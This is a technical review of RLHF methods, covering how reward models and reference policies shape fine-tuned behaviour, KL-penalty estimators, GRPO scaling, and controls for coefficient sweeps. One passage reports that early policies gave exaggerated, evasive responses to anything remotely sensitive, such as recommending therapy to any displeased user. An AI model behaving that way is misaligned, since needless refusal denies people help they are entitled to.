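Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early version of Anthropic's pipeline. They began with a 52-billion-parameter language model trained to behave as if its prompt contained sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with this model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first dataset had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness, all between responses from this model. Reinforcement learning then started from the same model, and the penalty measured distance from it.

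The reward model is normally also a language model, but with an output layer that produces a score instead of the next word. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) says the standard practice is to initialise the first reward model from a supervised fine-tuned model, which in many projects is also the reference policy.

Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. If r is the reward model's score, it predicts that raters choose response y₁ over y₂ with probability

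exp(r(y₁)) / ( exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) ).

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the raters' actual choice:

log( 1 + exp( r(rejected) − r(chosen) ) ).

The difference in reward between two responses is therefore the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second. A response with 0.1 more reward should win 52.5% of comparisons, and one with 1 more should win 73%. The loss depends only on differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't fix the overall level of the rewards.

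Bai and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, and they thought it might be "wholly unnecessary". Lowering β to zero would have changed little in these runs. But the reference policy had written every response in the first dataset, and sweeping β would not have removed its influence on the reward model through that data.

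### Behaviours that never vary in the comparisons

Suppose every response in the comparisons opens with "Great question!". Adding or subtracting five points for the phrase shifts both scores in each pair equally, so the loss doesn't change. The raters' choices therefore contain no information about the phrase, but the reward model will still score a response without it, extrapolating from its starting weights and whatever else it has learned. Once reinforcement learning produces such a response, the extrapolated score determines whether the phrase disappears.

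A behaviour that is very common but not universal causes a milder version of the same problem. If 99% of responses have the phrase, only about 2% of pairs contain one response with it and one without, which is about 870 pairs in a dataset of 44,000 comparisons. The standard error of a reward gap estimated from n such pairs is roughly 2/√n, or 0.07 here. If 99.9% of responses have the phrase, there are only 88 such pairs and the standard error is 0.21, too large to detect a true gap of 0.1. Optimisation then magnifies the error. At β = 0.01, an error of 0.21 multiplies or divides the odds of the phrase by about a billion.

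The same gap in the data can affect behaviours that the reference policy lacks. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more harmful response when they tried to provoke the model, so those conversations tended to get worse. Beyond the first turn, the data contained few sophisticated replies to harmful requests, such as explanations of why a request is harmful. Bai and colleagues found that many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the data did little to distinguish good refusals from evasive ones.

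### Scores for unfamiliar text

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly because a reward model can be unreliable on text unlike its training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called for reward models that stay accurate in situations the policy has never visited, and identified the shift in data as the obstacle. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that in language models, the reward model usually learns from the initial model's outputs, most of which deserve low rewards, and can become miscalibrated as the policy reaches higher rewards.

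*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data but whose scores diverged on other data. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more than those from different runs, and they overrated the same responses. Averaging several reward models fine-tuned from the same weights therefore doesn't remove errors that come from those weights.

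Reward models can score unfamiliar text too high or too low. Bai and colleagues' reward models scored a detailed but inaccurate explanation of the US presidential election much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. People had written both answers, and the researchers suggest that the models made this error because they had been trained only on text by language models. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models and reports biases against African American Language. Unfamiliarity could contribute to such a bias, but so could the raters' preferences.

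If the reward model scores unfamiliar text too low, the reward appears in a sweep to favour the reference policy's habits. If it scores unfamiliar text too high, the policy abandons those habits as β falls, so the raters appear to dislike them.

Some reward models work well on text from models they weren't trained on. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge that estimated the probability that an answer was correct. The judge was calibrated on answers from four other models, then frozen and used to train Qwen3-1.7B. On 25,600 of Qwen's answers collected during training, the average gap between the judge's stated probability and the true success rate was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward also never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. This is encouraging for questions with known answers, but a judge can be well calibrated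 about correctness and still give higher scores to an arbitrary style.

### Preferences inherited from the starting weights

A reward model can also get preferences from its starting weights. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

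*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in ten leading reward models. It used a psychological dictionary that separates words about *agency*, or individual achievement, from words about *communion*, or relationships. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The underlying language models already showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to these words, both before and after instruction tuning.

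Existing reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate it. Even the largest dataset did not close the gap between a Qwen-based reward model and the others.

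A large gap remained between a published pair of reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, after they were trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the language model's preferences.

Malik and colleagues found a related tendency in full responses, which are a broader test than one-word answers. They had eight language models respond to 977 prompts, then used reward models to rank the responses. Reward models built on Tulu (the Allen Institute's open model family), Llama or Qwen each ranked their own family's responses slightly higher than the other reward models did. Training on comparisons that included Tulu's outputs also made reward models favour Tulu's responses, but the effect of the starting weights remained when the researchers separated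 the reward models by training data.

Christian and colleagues conclude that work on the KL penalty addresses only half the problem, because the reward model also carries over biases from pretraining. In their experiments, the reward model inherited preferences from its base model. When the reward model and the reference policy come from the same base model, as they often do, those preferences are also the reference policy's.

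### A reward that contains the reference policy

A simple formula shows what such a preference does to a sweep. Suppose the reward model has learned the raters' true reward r(y) plus a bonus for responses that are probable under the reference policy:

learned reward = r(y) + c · log π_ref(y).

Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) · exp( r(y)/β ).

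As β falls, the reward term grows. If c is zero, the exponent on the reference policy's probabilities stays at 1. If c is positive, that exponent grows too, so the reference policy's influence doesn't fade.

The same result appears in the training objective. With H for the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, the objective becomes

E[r] − c · H(policy) − (β + c) · KL(policy || reference).

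A run at β = 0 therefore still has an implicit KL penalty with coefficient c. It also has a term that discourages variety, so removing the explicit penalty could narrow the outputs even if the raters had no preference among them.

Suppose a reference policy gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%. Raters prefer B by 0.1, and c is also 0.1. The bonus for A over B is 0.1 · ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.139, so the learned reward favours A by about 0.039.

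| β | Share of A with the raters' reward | Share of A with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.05 | 35.1% | 89.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.5% |

A researcher who ran this sweep would see A become more common as the penalty weakened and correctly conclude that the learned reward favoured it. But the raters preferred B, so it would be wrong to attribute the increase to their preferences, and giving them new instructions wouldn't solve the problem.

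Sweeping β can't expose the mistake, because the sign of the learned gap doesn't depend on β. In this example, A rises throughout the sweep if c is above 0.072 and falls throughout if c is below it. The bonus grows as the habit becomes more common. When the habit appears 99% of the time and the alternative 1%, c = 0.1 adds 0.46 points, enough to outweigh the preference of raters who chose the alternative in 61% of comparisons.

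### How realistic is the formula?

The formula is exact in one case. Researchers can use a policy trained with DPO as a reward model by comparing its log-probabilities with those of its own reference model. *Rejected Dialects* scores DPO models in this way. If b is the KL coefficient in DPO, the ideal trained model satisfies

b · log π(y) = r(y) + b · log π_ref(y) − a constant for the prompt.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's recovers the raters' reward. Using the trained model's log-probability alone gives the biased reward above, with c = b.

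For ordinary reward models, the formula is only a rough approximation. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so two acceptable answers can easily differ by 50 nats. With c = 0.1, that would change the reward by five points, more than most differences in quality would. A positive c would also favour short answers, since each extra token lowers the log-probability, whereas many reward models favour long ones. The example works because it treats A and B as two indivisible options.

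*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* also found clear differences between reward scores and log-probabilities. Words like "The" and "A" ranked high among the language models' likely answers. Base Gemma models ranked "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" near the top, but the reward models did not. Preference training evidently changes more than a single added term can describe.

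*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring c. The researchers took 4,800 responses by 24 language models and calculated how probable each response was, per byte of text, under ten other models. To isolate each of the ten models' style, they subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from that model's value. They then correlated this difference with the scores that five reward models gave the responses.

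The average size of the correlation was 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model. For individual pairs of reward model and language model, it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in reward ranks. The correlation isn't necessarily a bias, because text that resembles a strong model's writing may be better. If c is negative, the reward model gives lower scores to text that resembles the reference policy's, so the sweep exaggerates how much raters dislike the reference policy's habits.

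### Reward models from the policy's own lineage

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's origin can have a large effect on reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, with each of 17 reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Some of the reward models started from Tulu, others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each was trained on a Tulu dataset of 270,000 comparisons, a Skywork dataset of about 80,000, or both.

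The table shows the reward models trained at one common learning rate, apart from a control with reversed labels. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests of general ability. The last column instead gives the average score on a different set of tests when the reward model chooses the best of 16 responses from the policy before PPO.

| Reward model's starting weights | Comparisons | Score after PPO | Best of 16 |
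|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 59.5, 60.3 | 53.6, 53.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 54.5, 55.8 | 56.4, 55.7 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 57.0, 58.5 | 50.0, 49.2 |

Starting the reward model from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, with the same training comparisons, lowered the final score by 3 to 6 points, erasing most or all of the improvement from PPO. Yet the Llama-based reward models were better at choosing among 16 responses and scored higher on the accuracy benchmark.

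Choosing the best of 16 responses moves the output distribution by at most 1.8 nats. The Llama-based models could therefore judge the policy's original responses, and their problems seem to have begun when training moved the policy further away. They may have scored this new text unreliably. Alternatively, the Tulu-based models may have given higher scores to Tulu-like text, which would have acted as an extra KL penalty and incidentally protected the policy's abilities.

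Malik and colleagues confirmed that the difference remained at a KL coefficient of 0.0325. A higher coefficient would test the second explanation better, because if the Llama-based runs did worse due to too weak a penalty, a stronger one should help them more than it helps the Tulu-based runs.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes *prompt shift*, where the questions change, from *response shift*, where another model writes the answers. The Skywork rows involve both. PPO used prompts from the Tulu dataset, so a reward model trained only on Skywork data had to score unfamiliar answers to unfamiliar questions, even when it shared the policy's starting weights.

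This experiment shows that the reward model's starting weights matter, but its scores measure general ability, so it doesn't show that those weights preserve any particular behaviour. It also uses only one policy, so perhaps Tulu-based reward models are better suited to PPO in general and would have beaten the Llama-based ones even with Llama Instruct as the policy. Finally, Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and diverged only in post-training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with unrelated models.

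### Refreshing the comparisons

Bai and colleagues tried to keep the reward model accurate by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. For about five weeks, they gave crowdworkers updated RLHF models roughly every week, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They had also collected comparisons of responses that an earlier reward model had selected, usually from 16 candidates.

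To test whether the source of the responses mattered, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses and another on the same number of comparisons, divided equally among original responses, selected responses and responses from RLHF models. They then trained a 52B policy with each reward model, using the same settings, and crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixed data. The improvement didn't come from having more comparisons, but it could have come from better responses, text more familiar to the reward model, or better raters. Bai and colleagues suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project.

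New comparisons help only if the behaviour varies between the outputs being compared. RLHF tends to make outputs more uniform, so later rounds may contain fewer contrasts than the first. Bai and colleagues partly compensated for this by using several versions of the policy at once. But if every version opens with "Great question!", comparing their outputs won't show whether raters prefer responses with the phrase.

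Cost is another obstacle. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) considered continuous human feedback infeasible for most open projects, so they trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to label new responses. Any preference this model inherited carries over into the new labels.

If each run in a sweep collects its own comparisons, refreshing also means that runs with different values of β have different reward models, so β is no longer the only thing that changes. A team could avoid this by collecting the new comparisons first, training one reward model and using it unchanged in every run.

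### Comparisons from unrelated models

Collecting responses from several models is a cheaper way to get more variety. If only some of the models use the stock phrase, raters can express a preference about it. The reward model is also trained on a wider range of text. But the models have to differ in the behaviour being studied, and language models share many behaviours. Fein and colleagues point out that popular open datasets contain many responses from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so a reward model trained on a supposedly neutral dataset may still have been trained on text in the reference policy's style.

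Training a reward model on more varied comparisons doesn't remove the influence of its starting weights. The Tulu dataset included responses from many models, yet reward models trained on it still tended to favour responses from their own model family. A team can choose starting weights unrelated to the reference policy, but the results with Llama-based reward models suggest that this may hurt training.

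Training a reward model on outputs from different models can also introduce a new shortcut. If the model that avoids the phrase also gives better answers, the reward model may learn to give responses containing the phrase lower scores because the phrase identifies the weaker model. Comparing responses with and without the phrase from the same model would help to separate the effect of the phrase from the difference in quality between models.

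### A crossed design

A reference policy can influence the fine-tuned model through the KL penalty and through the comparisons used to train the reward model. A crossed design can separate these two effects. In this design, one reward model is trained on responses from each of two reference policies, and a KL-coefficient sweep is run for each of the four combinations of reference policy and reward model. The prompts, raters and reward models' starting weights stay the same throughout, and the starting weights should preferably come from a third, unrelated model.

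Suppose policy 1 gives answer A 80% of the time and policy 2 gives it 20% of the time. As before, raters prefer B by 0.1, and each reward model adds c = 0.1 times the log-probability under the policy that wrote its comparisons. At β = 0.05, the optimal shares of A are:

| Reference policy | Comparisons from policy 1 | Comparisons from policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| Policy 2 | 35.1% | 0.2% |

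The rows differ because the penalty preserves each reference policy's proportions, and the columns differ because each reward model gives higher scores to behaviours typical of the policy whose outputs it was trained on. If the reward models had learned only the raters' preferences, the two columns would be identical.

Switching the source of the comparisons changes the log-odds by 5.5, and switching the reference policy changes them by 2.8. Lowering β increases the first difference but not the second. The design can therefore show whether a behaviour that persists at low β depends on the source of the comparisons. At β = 0, the two rows differ only because of the initial policy, provided that each run starts from its own reference policy.

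Averaging the two columns also recovers the raters' preference in this example. The log-odds change from the reference policy by +0.8 with one reward model and −4.8 with the other, and the average, −2, equals −0.1/β. This works because the two policies' biases are equal in size and opposite in direction. If both policies used A 80% of the time, both columns would show the same wrong result.

The experiment by Malik and colleagues covers several columns of the grid but only one row. A full version would take a lot of compute, since even four cells require 60 runs with five coefficients and three random seeds in each. Using small models or a few well-chosen coefficients would make it more practical.

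### Edited pairs

A researcher can directly test how a reward model scores one behaviour by editing a response so that only that behaviour changes, then comparing the scores for the two versions. Fein and colleagues did this for expressions of doubt, giving five reward models the same answer with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five gave higher scores to the version without the opening, even when the answer was wrong.

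Raters can judge the same edited pairs. If the reward model favours the phrase by 0.04 and the raters disfavour it by 0.1, the difference measures the reward model's error without any reinforcement learning. But detecting a preference as small as 0.1 takes about 1,600 judgements, the number needed to bring the standard error below 0.05.

A team can also add edited pairs to the reward model's training data to supply the contrast that the reference policy's own responses lack. Raters should label these pairs, because otherwise the labels reflect the researcher's own preferences. Such corrections can go too far. Fein and colleagues report that some recent reward models now penalise correct answers for being verbose, after their developers tried to remove a preference for long answers.

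Edits also rarely change just one thing. To test length, Fein and colleagues had a model lengthen correct solutions from about 171 to 477 words on average, which also changed how much information each sentence contained. An edited response can also be unfamiliar to the reward model. Edited pairs can test only the behaviours someone has thought of.

Fein and colleagues also used edited pairs to repair existing reward models without retraining them. They averaged the internal activations for each version, subtracted one average from the other, and removed the resulting direction from the model's representation. This reduced biases about length and expressed doubt, and average accuracy on Malik's benchmark fell by less than one point. But it couldn't reduce sycophancy without also reducing useful agreement. They expect the preference for particular models' styles, which matters most here, to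 also be hard to correct with such a simple method.

### Traces of the problem in verifiable rewards

Replacing the reward model with a program that checks answers removes the preferences inherited from the reference policy's outputs, at least for tasks with checkable answers, because the reward no longer depends on whose style a response resembles.

Some methods that work without a checker reintroduce a language model's preferences into the reward. *RLPR* (2025) extends RLVR to tasks without a checker by rewarding reasoning that makes the known answer more probable under a language model. It subtracts the probability the model gives the answer when there is no reasoning, because some answers are more probable than others from the start. This removes bias caused by the question or the answer, but if a familiar style of reasoning makes the model more confident in the answer, the reward still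 favours that style.

The reference policy can also influence an ordinary checker's rewards by affecting which tasks are used. Teams often remove problems that the reference policy never solves, as Lai and colleagues did in one of their experiments on forgetting.

Suppose half the problems in a dataset can be solved only with algebra and half only with geometry, and each method always works on its own half. The reference policy uses algebra in 95% of its attempts, whatever the problem. The team samples eight attempts at each problem and discards the problems that none of the attempts solve. This keeps nearly all the algebra problems but removes 66% of the geometry problems, so the remaining dataset is about 75% algebra.

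Always using algebra and always using geometry would earn the same average reward on the full dataset, but algebra earns three times as much on the filtered one. If the policy has trouble telling which method a problem needs, training will favour algebra at every β, including zero. The checker is accurate, but the reward favours algebra only because the reference policy's habits determined which problems remained after filtering.

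Filtering doesn't change the reward on any individual problem, so a researcher can look for this effect by comparing a sweep on the problems the filter kept with one on the full dataset. Filtering with several unrelated models would also help, since the filter would keep a problem if any of them could solve it. If the models all shared a weakness, the filter would still remove the problems they couldn't solve because of it.

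## Controls that a sweep needs

Two runs with the same KL coefficient, β, can be under very different pressure to stay near the reference policy. The pressure also depends on how the code estimates the KL divergence, where the estimate enters the objective, how the recipe scales rewards and how long the responses are. Even when the penalty works as intended, a behaviour can survive or disappear for reasons that comparing coefficients doesn't reveal.

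### Estimators and placement

Implementations estimate the KL divergence token by token. For a sampled token, let δ be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. Three estimators are common:

- k1 = −log δ
- k2 = (log δ)² / 2
- k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

The k1 and k3 estimators equal the true divergence when averaged over the policy's own samples, while k2 only approximates it. Many recipes use k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimator's average is correct.

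The gradient depends on where the recipe puts the KL estimate. If the recipe subtracts it from the reward, the estimate is a fixed number that lowers or raises the response's score. If the recipe adds it to the loss, training differentiates the estimate's formula. With k1 in the loss, the reference policy's log-probability is a constant and drops out of the derivative. The remaining term averages to zero because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. The penalty then contributes only noise, and no value of β pulls the policy towards the reference.

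Suppose the reference policy opens 90% of its answers with "Great question!" and training has made the phrase less common. If we treat the opening as a single choice, the table shows the penalty's average push on the phrase's score (its logit), as a multiple of β. A positive number means the penalty pushes the phrase back toward its original frequency.

| Current share of the phrase | k1 in reward | k3 in loss | k3 in reward | k1 in loss |
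|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.89 | −0.82 | 0 |

Only k1 in the reward gives the gradient of the usual penalty. GRPO's standard form, k3 in the loss, gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(reference || policy), at each token. When only 1% of responses still contain the phrase, this gradient is 13 times as strong as the usual penalty's. But nearly all of it comes from those responses, so most small batches miss it and a few produce a very large update.

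When the k3 estimator is part of the reward, the KL penalty can push the policy away from the reference. The estimator is positive for any token whose probability has risen or fallen, so a phrase that has become rare loses reward whenever it appears. Below a share of about 27%, the penalty eliminates the phrase, and a larger β eliminates it faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. With k1 in the loss, some runs were unstable, and the stable ones performed about as well as runs without a penalty.

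The other two combinations trained stably, but the same β still led to different models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average score over three seeds on a mathematics test was 64.0% with k1 in the reward and 61.3% with k3 in the loss. On college physics, which wasn't in the training data, the averages were 50.8% and 42.9%. Shah and colleagues attribute the gap to the biased gradient of k3 in the loss.

In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tracked the distance from the reference policy. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO, each with k1, k2 or k3 in the loss at β = 0.5, and compared these runs with runs that had no penalty. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks.

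| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| No penalty | 31.3 | 41.4 |
| k1 in loss | 30.9 | 41.8 |
| k2 in loss | 24.0 | 29.6 |
| k3 in loss | 24.1 | 31.4 |

The k1 runs were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty, except that late in training the 7B policy drifted further from the reference with k1 than without a penalty. With k2, both models stayed closer to the reference than with k3. A researcher who swept β with k1 in the loss would find every behaviour equally common at β = 0 and β = 0.5, and might conclude that the penalty preserved none of them. Checking that realised KL falls as β rises would catch this mistake.

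Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward, but their proof treats the whole response as a single action. When code applies k2 to each token separately, the update leaves out each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, as in UK AISI's account of reasoning that omits an exploit. Shah and colleagues show that adding the estimator to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, provided the model trains only on fresh samples.

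The placement of the KL penalty may also partly explain why PPO preserved minority solution formats and GRPO did not in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. But if their GRPO recipe used the k3 estimator, the penalty's average push on a fading format was stronger than in PPO. GRPO's failure to preserve these formats would then have to come from something else, such as batches that no longer contained them.

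### The effective coefficient

Because GRPO divides advantages by σ, the standard deviation of rewards in the group, but not a penalty in the loss, the update for one group is

(reward term)/σ − β · (penalty term)
= (1/σ) · [ reward term − βσ · (penalty term) ].

The effective KL coefficient is βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in a prompt's group. With pass/fail rewards and large groups, σ is √(p(1 − p)) for a prompt that the policy solves with probability p. The balance between the penalty and the reward therefore changes as the policy learns, even if β stays fixed.

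In small groups, the rewards are often all equal, so only the penalty contributes to the update. With eight responses per group and a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups. Averaged over all groups, the effective coefficient is then about 0.38β, compared with 0.54β at a success rate of 50%.

Some recipes discard groups in which every response gets the same reward. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) do so in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* because the KL and entropy terms would otherwise gain weight relative to the reward. In the example with eight responses, discarding these groups lowers the effective coefficient at a 1% success rate from 0.38β to about 0.03β, so a filter used only to save computation can also weaken the penalty more than tenfold on hard prompts.

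Learned reward models can produce more extreme cases. In an example by Liu and colleagues, four responses earn either 0.99999 or 1.00001, and normalisation gives them advantages of about ±0.87, as large as if two answers had been right and two wrong. The effective coefficient is then about a hundred-thousandth of β. They suggest setting a minimum for σ, such as 0.1. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalising also avoids the problem, because normalisation then scales both by the same factor.

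Response length also matters because the reward is given once per response, while the penalty is summed over every token. A difference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.001 for the short response and 0.1 for the long one. A coefficient that is negligible for chat can therefore be substantial for a model that writes long reasoning.

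To make a sweep comparable with others, a team should report β, the KL estimator and its placement, the reward scaling, any filtering of groups, and the typical response length.

### Starting away from the reference policy

In most runs, the initial policy is also the reference policy, so the KL divergence starts at zero. If it is still low at the end, the penalty may have kept the policy close to the reference, or nothing may have pushed it away. A Skywork-OR1 experiment separates these possibilities.

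He and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long reasoning, with β at 0.001 and k3 in the loss. They started a second stage from that checkpoint, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. They kept β at 0.001 in one run and set it to zero in another. The penalty still measured distance from the original model, so the initial and reference policies now differed.

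With the penalty on, realised KL quickly fell towards zero. Scores on AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, improved little once the policy was close to the original model again. The team therefore trained its released models with β set to zero in every stage.

Without a training signal, the policy would have stayed where it started and the KL divergence would have remained at its initial level, so a fall towards zero means that something moved the policy back towards the original model. Only the penalty refers to that model. The run at β = 0 also started from the same checkpoint, which controls for the possibility that the new stage would have moved the policy back without a penalty.

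It is less clear why the same coefficient let the policy move away in the first stage, but one possible reason is the length limit. In other runs from the same original model, He and colleagues began with a limit of 8,000 tokens. About 40% of responses initially hit the limit and scored zero, and training cut the average response on AIME24 from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. If the first stage of the KL experiment also rewarded short answers, the higher limit would have removed much of that pressure, leaving the penalty to pull the policy back towards longer ones. This is a guess that could be checked against response lengths from the penalised run.

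The experiment measured test scores and distance, not a particular behaviour, and it used only one coefficient above zero. Both runs also had an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output and whose weight adjusts when entropy falls below a target. Changing β can affect entropy and therefore this weight, so the two runs may have differed in more than the penalty. In a sweep, it is safer to fix the weight of any such term, or at least record it.

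### Resetting the reference policy

Training can also stall when the policy moves far from a fixed reference. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the 2025 method ProRL addresses this by periodically resetting the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also resets the reference, because the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. Both also restart the optimiser, which otherwise carries over information from earlier updates.

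Resetting the reference policy during training weakens the pull towards the original model. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the policy after the first period is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). This becomes the new reference, so the policy after the second period is proportional to π_ref · exp(2r/β). After n periods, the optimum is the same as with the original reference and a coefficient of β/n.

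Suppose again that the phrase starts at 90% and lowers the reward by 0.1. At β = 0.1, its share falls to 77% after one period, 55% after two and 31% after three. A researcher who knew only that β had stayed at 0.1 might think the penalty had failed, although it worked as designed in every period.

Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference policy with a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered β to β/n in period n. In theory, both lead to the same policy. The schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets, so lowering β can't fully replace them. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets keep the policy near the region where the reward model was reliable in the previous period.

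*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the policy can improve much only if the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak, and that a weak penalty can't stop the policy from losing good responses the original model could produce. Resets can preserve those responses if training solves each period's problem accurately enough. A behaviour that survives a run with resets may therefore have survived because training was slow and stable, not because of a lasting pull towards the original model.

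Resetting the reference policy can also test whether the penalty was holding a behaviour in place against the reward. If it was, the behaviour should become less common after the reset. A comparison run should restart the optimiser at the same point but keep the old reference, since the restart could itself change the behaviour.

### Equal distance as well as equal steps

If a researcher compares runs only after the same number of steps, the early-stopping effect that Gao and colleagues found is a serious alternative explanation to anchoring.

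A higher KL coefficient (β) can preserve a behaviour just by slowing training. To check for this, a researcher can save checkpoints throughout every run and plot the share of outputs that show the behaviour against the realised KL from the reference policy. If the curves for different coefficients overlap, the penalty preserved the behaviour only by slowing training. If a run with a higher β keeps more of the behaviour at the same KL, the penalty protected that behaviour in particular.

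The comparison at equal steps is still useful, because a penalised run may need many more updates to reach a given distance, and rare behaviours can disappear by chance during those extra updates. A change in the behaviour also contributes to the distance. Dropping a phrase that the reference policy uses 90% of the time adds 2.3 nats by itself, so if two policies are both 3 nats from the reference and only one kept the phrase, that one must have changed more in other ways.

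Realised KL has to come from the same estimator in every run, and k3 can be a poor choice. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow normal distribution whose true KL divergence from a much wider reference is 1.134. In four trials with 10,000 samples each, k1 gave estimates between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3 gave estimates between 0.66 and 0.98. The average of k3 depends partly on outcomes that are common under the reference but almost absent from the samples, such as a behaviour that training has nearly eliminated. Using k1, summed over whole responses to a fixed set of prompts, is safer.

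### More coefficients, more seeds and longer runs

With only two coefficients, a researcher can miss a behaviour that becomes more common and then less common as β falls. A better range runs from a coefficient large enough that the policy barely moves to one small enough that realised KL is about the same as without a penalty. Each value can be a fixed fraction of the one before, such as a third, because changes in β often have effects across several orders of magnitude.

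Repeating each run with different random seeds guards against chance differences. If the share of responses showing a behaviour at the end of training has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between seeds, the difference between two coefficients with three seeds each has a standard error of about 8 points, so a 10-point difference would be weak evidence of an effect. Sampling more responses from each finished model doesn't reduce this error, because the variation comes from training.

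The run at β = 0 should also continue after the reward levels off. Otherwise a behaviour that the reward disfavours may survive only because training stopped too soon. If the behaviour's share is still changing when training ends, the result is only a lower or upper bound on its final value.

Long runs without a penalty can collapse. Shah and colleagues trained models on samples from older versions of the policy, a common way to save time in large systems. Training was unstable without a penalty, but using either the k1 KL estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss stabilised it at β = 0.005. A behaviour can disappear in a collapsing run even if the reward didn't disfavour it. To prevent collapse, a team running a sweep could try fresher samples or a lower learning rate. It could also penalise distance from a recent snapshot of the policy, but every run in the sweep would then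 need the same extra term.

### Removing the behaviour before training

Skywork's second stage began with a policy that differed from the reference in many ways. A more precise version would use supervised training to make one behaviour rare, then start reinforcement learning from that model while keeping the original as the reference. Ignoring random drift, each explanation predicts a different combination of results:

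| Explanation in the original run | Original start, β = 0 | Behaviour made rare, β = 0 | Behaviour made rare, original penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored by the penalty | Falls | Stays rare | Returns to its level in the original run |
| Favoured by the reward | Stays or rises | Returns | Returns |
| Left alone | Stays | Stays rare | Returns to the reference policy's level |

This control is needed because a behaviour can survive at β = 0 without being useful to the reward. If the behaviour is removed and doesn't return at β = 0, it probably survived because nothing in training acted on it. A return with the penalty on is less informative, because the penalty applies to any difference from the reference and can restore a behaviour that would have survived the original run without it.

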